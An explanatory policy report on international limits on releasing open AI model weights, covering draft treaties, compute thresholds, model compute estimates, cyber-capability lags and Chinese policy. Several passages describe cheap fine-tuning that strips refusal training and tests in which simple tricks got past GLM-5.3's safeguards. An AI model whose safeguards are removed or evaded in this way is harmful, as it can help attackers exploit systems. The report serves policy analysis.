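# Open-model states and international limits on releasing AI model weights

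## What would a ban on releasing model weights require of a state?

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. Developers produce them through training, a long and expensive computation over large amounts of data. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights of their models private and let people use these "closed" models only through a website or a paid service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Companies in China, the United States and France publish open-weight models, and governments elsewhere count on being able to use them.

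Proposals for international AI agreements usually set a threshold of capability or training compute above which a rule applies. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A ban on publishing the weights of models above a threshold would need the consent of the states whose companies publish them, and the states that download these weights would lose access to new ones.

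Governments often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, explains the difference. Open-source software is code that anyone may inspect, change and pass on under a standard licence. Most "open" AI releases hold back the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The missing parts hardly matter for a release ban, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it. Access ranges from models that never leave the company, through hosted services, to full release of weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary where the weights become public.

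### Why publication is permanent

A company that hosts a model can correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, screening users' requests, closing an account or adding a safeguard overnight. It loses this control once it publishes the weights, because anyone with the file can copy, modify, host and share it without the developer's knowledge, and taking down the original page does not remove the copies. Licence terms are a weak substitute for this control. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese users put them to military purposes.

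Releasing a model's weights also makes its safeguards less reliable. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which the user now controls. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new data, can remove the refusals at little cost. Users sometimes weaken them by accident, and standard evaluations often fail to detect the change. According to *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the countermeasures that work for hosted models do not work reliably once the weights are widely available.

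A rule on release has to take effect before publication. A fine or a prison sentence may deter the next developer, but it cannot bring the weights back, and a regulator who approves a release accepts the risk of whatever people do with the model for as long as copies exist. The size of that risk is open to dispute. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model. They worry that a more capable model could be dangerous and that people would notice only after its release.

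### Four rules that are easy to confuse

"Banning open weights" can mean quite different things, and a government that accepts one of them has not accepted the others.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| National rule on domestic developers | Companies, universities and individuals under one state's law | Publication anywhere else |
| Export control | Anyone sending controlled weights out of the country | Circulation at home, at least in principle |
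| Ban on using foreign models | Domestic users, perhaps only public bodies | Publication, and use in other countries |
| Binding international release prohibition | Every signatory state and, through its laws, every developer in its jurisdiction | Non-signatories, and copies already in circulation |

NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from the same 2024 report, lists export controls and prohibitions on wide distribution among the forms that American restrictions could take. Posting a file on the open internet makes it available in every country, so an export control strict enough to cover open weights is in effect a ban on releasing them domestically.

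Unlike a ban on releasing weights, a ban on foreign models is meant to protect a government from a supplier it distrusts, and it does not limit who else holds the weights. A state can ban foreign models while urging its own companies to publish more weights.

A national ban doesn't stop developers in other countries from releasing model weights. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions about hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model, and, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes, open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably. If the US government had blocked the release, people looking for that level of help could have downloaded a Chinese model instead. This is the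 main argument for an international rule, but it also means that such a rule would achieve little unless the main producer states joined.

States could agree on an international rule that limits releases without banning them, such as one requiring tests, a delay or a licence before release. Özcan and colleagues favour a graded system in which developers must demonstrate safety to release models more openly.

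### The most detailed draft bans training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

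The core of the draft is a set of limits on training:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, reach that figure in roughly a week.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance to a Coalition Technical Body, with all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. The run may use only techniques on an approved list.
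- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal. The same sixteen chips would need two years to get there.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, must be housed in a declared facility open to inspection. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

The United States and China share control. They are the only initial members of the Executive Council, which acts by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the technical body. A training run in the middle band needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and either side may refuse, so a laboratory in Paris or Bengaluru would need permission from both countries to train a mid-sized model. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a near-identical text on the companion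 site of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its fifteen-seat council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, decides most matters by majority. The choice between the two designs matters a great deal to countries like France and India, though it would hardly change the work of chip inspectors.

The MIRI draft has no article on publishing weights. Article VIII forbids parties to publish banned research, but that covers methods of building stronger AI, not finished models. An appendix recommends that the United States work with China on open-weight standards for models that could help someone make biological or other mass-casualty weapons. The most direct passage is a note to the training article. According to the note, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them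 with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Scher and colleagues judge it feasible to stop people from making large modifications to such models, but not from using them.

The omission makes sense for most future models. If nobody may train a model above 10^24 FLOP, there will be no new ones to release, so a separate release ban at the same threshold would be redundant.

The redundancy is only partial, though. The strongest closed models that exist when the agreement takes effect would stay legal, and no article would stop their owners from publishing the weights. Anyone could then fine-tune those models unmonitored with less than 10^22 FLOP, which is plenty for removing safeguards. The technical body may also authorise exceptions above the ban threshold, for medical uses for example, and those models would also have weights that could be released. In the middle band, American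 or Chinese inspectors may demand modifications, so they could presumably approve a model only if the developer keeps its weights private, but the draft does not state this power explicitly.

Scher and colleagues' approach depends on halting training before anyone produces a dangerous model. Once one exists, they write, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously that dangerous, but this judgement becomes weaker with each stronger model that developers train before states sign an agreement. A release ban therefore becomes more necessary the later a training ban comes, because there will be more closed models whose release could be dangerous.

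Other treaty proposals also start from compute. The main provision of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, is a ban on developing AI systems above a compute limit. *New AI safety treaty paper out* introduces a proposal for strict oversight above a threshold, including compulsory audits and information security. If the information security requirement covers weights, it would rule out publishing them even without mentioning open models.

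### What a release article would add

If negotiators added a clause to such a draft forbidding parties to permit the publication of weights above the threshold, a signatory would first have to pass a law, because a treaty binds governments and the weights belong to companies, universities and sometimes individuals. The MIRI draft would require similar steps for its limits on training and research. Each party must prevent forbidden training by any entity in its jurisdiction, create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, and enact penalties severe enough to deter violations.

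The law would have to define what counts as publishing weights. A public download page would clearly count, but legislators would have to decide whether to include files restricted to registered researchers, licences sold to a thousand business customers, and transfers to a foreign subsidiary. They would also have to decide whether the ban covers modified copies of a forbidden model and how to treat distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

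The state would also need a threshold for deciding which models the ban covers. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use compute instead. A release rule has less of this problem because evaluators can test the finished model. The state would need a body able to run such tests, including on versions that someone has deliberately fine-tuned for harm, or it would have to trust another state's results. Even good tests would not settle every case. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and drawbacks of open release, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if only one has ready substitutes.

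A signatory that took the ban seriously would have to supervise security even at companies that never meant to publish their weights, because a stolen or leaked file does the same damage as a published one. It would also need authority over the sites that host models. Hugging Face, the main repository, carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025.

An illegal release of weights would be easier to detect than an illegal training run, but harder to remedy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals by their hardware controls and finds that, as the compute needed for a violation falls, detecting hidden chips is the first task to fail. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A release is public by nature, so treaty partners would probably learn of it within hours,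 but that would be too late to stop the weights from spreading. The MIRI draft lets parties respond to violations with sanctions, cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes, which could halt a training run but could not recover released weights. Partners would therefore need confidence in each other's licensing offices beforehand, which is difficult for governments that do not trust each other.

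A state with no developers near the threshold would have to do little of this. It could sign and pass a short law, with no developers to enforce it against. But its companies, universities and ministries would no longer be able to download future models covered by the ban.

### Proposals that name publication

The clearest call to outlaw the release of weights came from a plan for American domestic law. The US State Department commissioned the plan from Gladstone AI, a four-person company, and received it in February 2024. It carried a note that it did not reflect government views. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* reported that the plan said authorities should urgently consider banning publication of the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the plan, told the magazine that after a dangerous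 release, "all you can do is just take the damage". He also said that open source was generally good for the world and that his team had looked hard for a way around the recommendation, but they were swayed by how cheaply users can remove safeguards.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy with the concern but asked whether open-source developers would then move to Europe. The plan's executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), addresses this by proposing interim American safeguards first, then a domestic regulator with licensing powers, and after that an international agency to monitor the same safeguards under international law. Allen's objection still applies fully to the years between the first American safeguards and the international agency.

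Campaigners have been less specific about weights. PauseAI (2024), a group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, asks all UN members for a treaty that would forbid training above 10^25 FLOP unless developers can guarantee safety. An international agency would approve deployments, and in the longer term states would consider limits on publishing new training algorithms. The proposal does not mention weights, and whether the agency's approval would be needed to post them for download is open to interpretation, because the developer would be enabling others to deploy the model rather than deploying it itself.

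There is a serious argument that states should not try to control weights at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights with encryption software, which spreads instantly as a digital file, and contrasts both with uranium centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. On this view, closing access pushes the danger into places that are harder to see, and governments should concentrate on hardware. The comparison works well for weights that are already public, but less well for a large model that one company has just finished training, because a state can identify and regulate the only holder. The paper still supports safety evaluations before release, as one of several layers of protection.

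### Why governments support open weights

Governments give three kinds of reason for wanting open models, and a release ban would affect each differently.

One argument for releasing model weights is national advantage. If developers around the world build on a country's models, its companies gain influence over tools and standards. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues cited a statement by a senior White House adviser as a sign of growing support for making the United States the leader in open-weight AI. A government that accepts this argument will first consider whether a ban binds its rivals.

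The sovereignty argument for open weights is that they make a state less dependent on foreign providers. AI sovereignty is a state's ability to run, adapt and govern AI without another state's or company's permission. A foreign provider can raise the price of a closed model, change it or cut it off, perhaps on its own government's orders. No provider can cut off a model whose weights are stored on a ministry's own servers, though the ministry still needs chips and electricity to run it.

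Access is about who can use the technology. NTIA (2024) said that open models bring AI tools to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals when it advised the US government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open weights then available. Poorer countries can make the same case for their whole economies.

A state may have all three reasons, and its ministries may care about different ones. That complicates any offer of compensation for giving up open releases. Cheap access to a hosted model might satisfy an education ministry but not a defence ministry, because someone else would still control the service.

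## Whose open models would a ban catch?

A state gives up little under a release ban if the threshold is well above the training compute of the models that its developers publish and its ministries download. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling on training in MIRI's draft treaty, would cover well-known open-weight models from China, the United States and France, but one at 10^26 might cover none of them. A government could reasonably sign one version and reject the other.

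### Estimating training compute

Few developers publish a FLOP count, but outsiders can estimate one from two figures that developers often do publish:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, each weight is used in roughly two operations to make the prediction and four more to calculate the correction.

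The word "active" matters because many large open models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks. Kimi K2, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, works this way. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and its main training run used 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives

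6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

or three times MIRI's ceiling. Someone who put in all 1 trillion parameters by mistake would get 9.3 × 10^25, about thirty times too much.

The sum leaves out any training after the main run. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version, at 4.2 × 10^24 and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24.

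When the token count is missing, the formula can instead show how many tokens it would take to reach a threshold. Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. A model of that size would reach 10^24 FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens and 10^25 after about 16 trillion. With the same amount of data as K2, it would fall just short of 10^25.

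### The models against three thresholds

The figures below come from Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues, who used the same database, round DeepSeek-R1 to 4 × 10^24 and gpt-oss-120b to 5 × 10^24. "Unknown" means only that there is no reliable estimate here, not that the developer has kept the numbers secret.

| Country | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
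| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Kimi K3 (2026) | Unknown | Almost certainly | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Unknown | Very likely | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| China | GLM-5.3 (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| China | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| China | Qwen3-235B (2025) | 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
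| China | DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| China | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Trinity Large (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| United States | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 4.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| United States | Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
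| France | Newer Mistral models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| France | Mistral Large 2 (2024) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |
| UAE | Falcon series | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco Metabrain (openness unconfirmed) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Probably | No |
| India | Sarvam 105B (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

The hedged entries come from solving the formula for the number of tokens a model would need to reach each threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would need 3.4 trillion tokens to reach 10^24 and 34 trillion to reach 10^25. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists India's Sarvam 105B among the open releases of early 2026. Even if all its parameters were active, Sarvam 105B would need about 16 trillion tokens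 to reach 10^25.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would affect all three established producer states. A ban at 10^25 FLOP, the level above which EU law presumes systemic risk and adds duties, would catch American and French models from 2024 but miss several newer Chinese ones, as well as gpt-oss-120b. This is mostly because of differences in model design. Llama 3.1-405B, unlike Kimi K2, uses all its parameters for every token, so its training took nearly thirteen times as much compute, even though Epoch AI's estimate implies almost exactly the same amount of training data.

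Such a ban might not have affected Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training the larger Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure it labels speculative, but Alibaba offered that model only as a hosted service.

No model in the table has an estimate above 10^26. The first model of any kind that Epoch AI estimates to be above that threshold is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI extrapolates that around 30 models will exceed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those totals include closed models, so they don't show when open models will exceed the threshold, but the gap may close soon.

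Several of these estimates are too rough to enforce a treaty with, so treaty partners would need the developers' own records. When a developer publishes too little for the formula, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and in its own check the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one test case, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the European line of 10^25, but the inferred figure was 1.5 × 10^25, above it. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 rests partly on this method, and if it is too high by the average factor, the true figure is just under 10^25.

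### How far open models trail closed ones

Negotiators could instead set the threshold by capability. If they set it at the level of today's best closed models, a producer state could go on publishing its open models roughly until they reached that level, so it would want to know how soon that will happen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an estimate for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between their release dates. AISI used two kinds of test:

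- Seventy short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging from beginner level to problems for people with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.
- Simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

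These results give a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result the weaker evidence because it has run fewer such tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But GLM-5.2 matched closed models that came before the jump in hacking ability AISI saw in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI does not claim that open models will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

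Kimi K3 was the next candidate. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service from 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and with the strongest American models, whose safeguards they had switched off.

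| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that gave full control, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete solutions in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. K3 also completed the simulation "The Last Ones" once, which suggests that it can break into a small, poorly defended company network after someone has given it initial access and told it to attack. However, the simulation has no active defenders, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench.

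K3 was much closer to the frontier on general ability. It scored 57.1 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the contrast. This is plausible because closed models with working safeguards produce few exploits for another model to learn from, but the joint tests do not show whether it is correct.

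By September, Z.ai had released a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without human help, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, but CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capability.

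In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI estimates a longer lag, with GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, so by Barry's estimate GLM-5.3 would match closed models from March at the latest, before Mythos Preview. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less well.

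Epoch AI's figure for general capability is smaller. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored between two closed models from the previous November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, shows a lag of about three months in October 2025, and a lag of seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture. The lag therefore depends on the skill, and a capability threshold for hacking would leave open developers more time than a threshold for general ability.

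Either way, the lag is a matter of months. If a treaty had set its limit at the level of the best closed models in early 2026, Chinese developers would have reached it before the end of that year.

### Who uses the models

States that release no open models still have a stake in a ban if they depend on other countries' releases, which now come largely from China. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, cites data from the repository Hugging Face showing that Chinese models took 41% of downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country.

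OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models, shows the same lead. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that open-weight models from five Chinese companies (Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai) held the top five places by weekly use in July 2026. Wing VC, an investment firm, put the Chinese open-weight share at about 61% of all tokens in May in *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that by mid-November Chinese models were processing 119.1 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter and had ranked first for 29 weeks in a row. It also cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads worldwide.

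One user or automated system can download the same file many times, so 10 billion downloads is a poor guide to the number of users. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Its customers can switch models easily and care about price, which favours cheap models. In AISI's tests, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

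Some users build new models on top of open ones. AI Singapore, a national programme, worked with Alibaba on Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages built on Alibaba's open Qwen. A ban would not affect the existing model, but a successor would need either a new Qwen that fell below the threshold or a different base model.

Published models can also carry restrictions on use. Willison (2026) points out that K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when he wrote. A release ban would still cover K3, since anyone can download its weights.

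### Why a compute threshold may not stay harmless

Epoch AI's data give a finance ministry reason to doubt that a ban at 10^25 FLOP is safe to sign, even if the table puts its country's models at half that level. In those data, training compute no longer closely tracks capability. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scores 126 on Epoch AI's capability index. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter as much compute and scores 148. Grok 4, from xAI, scores 147, though Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than eighty times the figure for K2.5.

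Better methods account for much of the change. Moonshot's engineers report that K3's design and training recipe are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. If that figure is right, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can train a model that would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 a year earlier, so a fixed threshold allows stronger models each year. Scher and colleagues expect the same of their own ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, and say models trained at that level could be much more capable than those of 2025 by the time an agreement took effect.

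Distillation weakens the link further, because the student's compute total excludes the compute someone else used to train the teacher. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai did together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers how companies with little compute stay close to the leaders, and distillation is one possible answer, but not the only one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis, says the simplest explanation for how such a small model can match the leading public American ones is that Z.ai is very good at its work.

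Moonshot also distils its own models. It trained nine teacher models for K3, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and merged their skills into the one it published. A treaty would have to specify whether the teachers' compute counts towards K3's total. If it doesn't, a developer can stay under the threshold by moving work into models it never releases. Counting the teachers' compute, however, could put a model over the threshold even if it looks safely below it.

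A country with efficient developers could benefit from this at first, because its companies could publish better models every year without crossing a fixed threshold. But as the models allowed under the threshold became more dangerous, it would no longer do what its supporters wanted, and they would press to lower it or replace it with a capability test. Their case would grow stronger as the country's laboratories achieved more below the threshold. Scher and colleagues already provide for changing the thresholds after their agreement takes effect.

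A government deciding whether to sign would therefore need to know who can change the threshold. Under MIRI's draft, China and the United States could each block any attempt to lower it, while France and India would have no vote.

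## Why does China back open weights, and what could change its mind?

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so a ban on releasing weights would achieve little if it left China out. On 17 July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, said in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Three months later two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on the country's largest models. The controls would barely affect open releases for now, but they would give officials a simple way to stop one.

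### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official slogan "open source and openness" to the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017. The plan appeared about a month after the Google paper that led to today's language models, so its drafters cannot have had open weights in mind. They meant open-source development in general and the sharing of technical advances between industries. Officials now use the phrase for open weights too, but it is still broader and vaguer than a promise to let companies publish every model.

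A second formula, which Xi stated in 2014, is that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. China's main regulation on generative AI makes this a legal principle by requiring the state to give the two equal emphasis. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, takes this to mean that officials know the two can conflict and insist on having both.

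Premier Li Qiang restated China's support for openness at the World AI Conference in July 2025. He said that China actively promotes open source and wants to work with other countries on software and hardware (Cao 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). He also listed AI proliferation among the technology's risks. The same day, the conference adopted a Global AI Governance Action Plan, a general call for cooperation. By December 2025, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) judged in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support had contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but they saw no guarantee that it would continue.

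Xi himself made four "observations" in his speech to the 2026 conference, published in an official English text as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. The first includes the line on open source. In the second, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI "always under human control", and told countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". The third is about cultural diversity, and the fourth is about the role of the United Nations. Near the end, he called for constant improvement of "measures to forestall loss of control". He did not mention model weights, a threshold or any rule on release.

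Specialists quoted in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* disagree about how much the warnings mean. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She doubts that he shares the worries of Western safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their speeches, and she links its new prominence to Chinese models approaching the frontier. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China concludes that Beijing is not ready to abandon open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

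Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to strike the balance. That seems right, since officials could cite one half of the speech or the other to justify almost any later decision on open weights.

### What the state gains

Open weights help China most in computing power, where it is weakest. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's compute and was two years behind as a result (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). In 2025 AI spending by America's four biggest technology companies came to $350 billion or more, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. AISI and Epoch AI measured a gap of months between open and closed models, so Liang's two-year estimate probably fits the gap in hardware better than the gap in models.

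A company with few chips has trouble serving millions of users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other people run the model on their own machines, and outside developers improve it at their own expense. American chip controls restrict what Chinese companies can train and host, but they do not stop a firm in Brazil or Kenya from running a Chinese model on chips it already has.

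Published models also help Chinese chipmakers. Liang said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, whose great advantage is that most AI software is written for its products. Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to an open model without waiting for its developer.

Influence abroad is another reason for China to back open weights. Developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. Webster expects some of these developers to view China more favorably, and some to buy cloud services from Alibaba. Cheap open models also undercut American companies that charge high prices for closed ones, which appeals to the Chinese government because the United States is trying to hold it back.

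Xi linked openness to help for poorer countries. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by Cheung and Wang, argues openly that China benefits in return, because countries using its open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that accompany them. He calls this using technology to carry rules. An article in Lawfare, an American legal journal, compares the approach to China's telecoms exports, with free weights taking the place of subsidised equipment. The comparison probably overstates the dependence, because replacing a national phone network takes years, while a software company can often switch to another model in an afternoon. It is more apt where a country also buys Chinese data centres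 and cloud services to run the models.

The sovereignty argument for open weights applies in China too, because ministries, banks and the army can fine-tune a model offline on classified data only if they hold its weights. Gu Lingyun of Peking University has described open weights as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty. But sovereignty is a poor reason to publish weights worldwide, because the government could have a domestic developer give them to Chinese institutions privately.

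### Why companies publish, and when they stop

Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing open weights. Z.ai (Zhipu) kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director there, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and then earn money from hosting it. He added that Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market because customers there would not trust a Chinese company's hosted service. Start-ups also learned from DeepSeek that an open release attracts investors and talented staff.

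These incentives are weaker for large companies. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has moved back and forth:

- It published most of the Qwen family but offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service. In January 2026 Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company, with engineers in favour of full release and managers more interested in the revenue from hosting.
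- It then kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed as well. Webster thinks the likeliest reason is commercial, since Alibaba has plenty of servers and wants customers who will buy its other cloud services.
- With Qwen 3.8 it returned to publishing the weights of its "Max" models, and now seeks a share of the revenue from other companies that host them.

Schaefer points out that training costs keep rising, which makes closed models more tempting for everyone. If Moonshot or Z.ai stopped publishing its best models next year, that would not show Beijing had ordered it to.

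A ban on releasing weights would also divide the industry. The companies with the most servers would lose the least. ByteDance would lose almost nothing, and might gain if rivals could no longer give away a comparable product. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would lose the strategy that made them known outside China. The commerce ministry hears from both groups when it consults industry.

### From private talks to a draft rule

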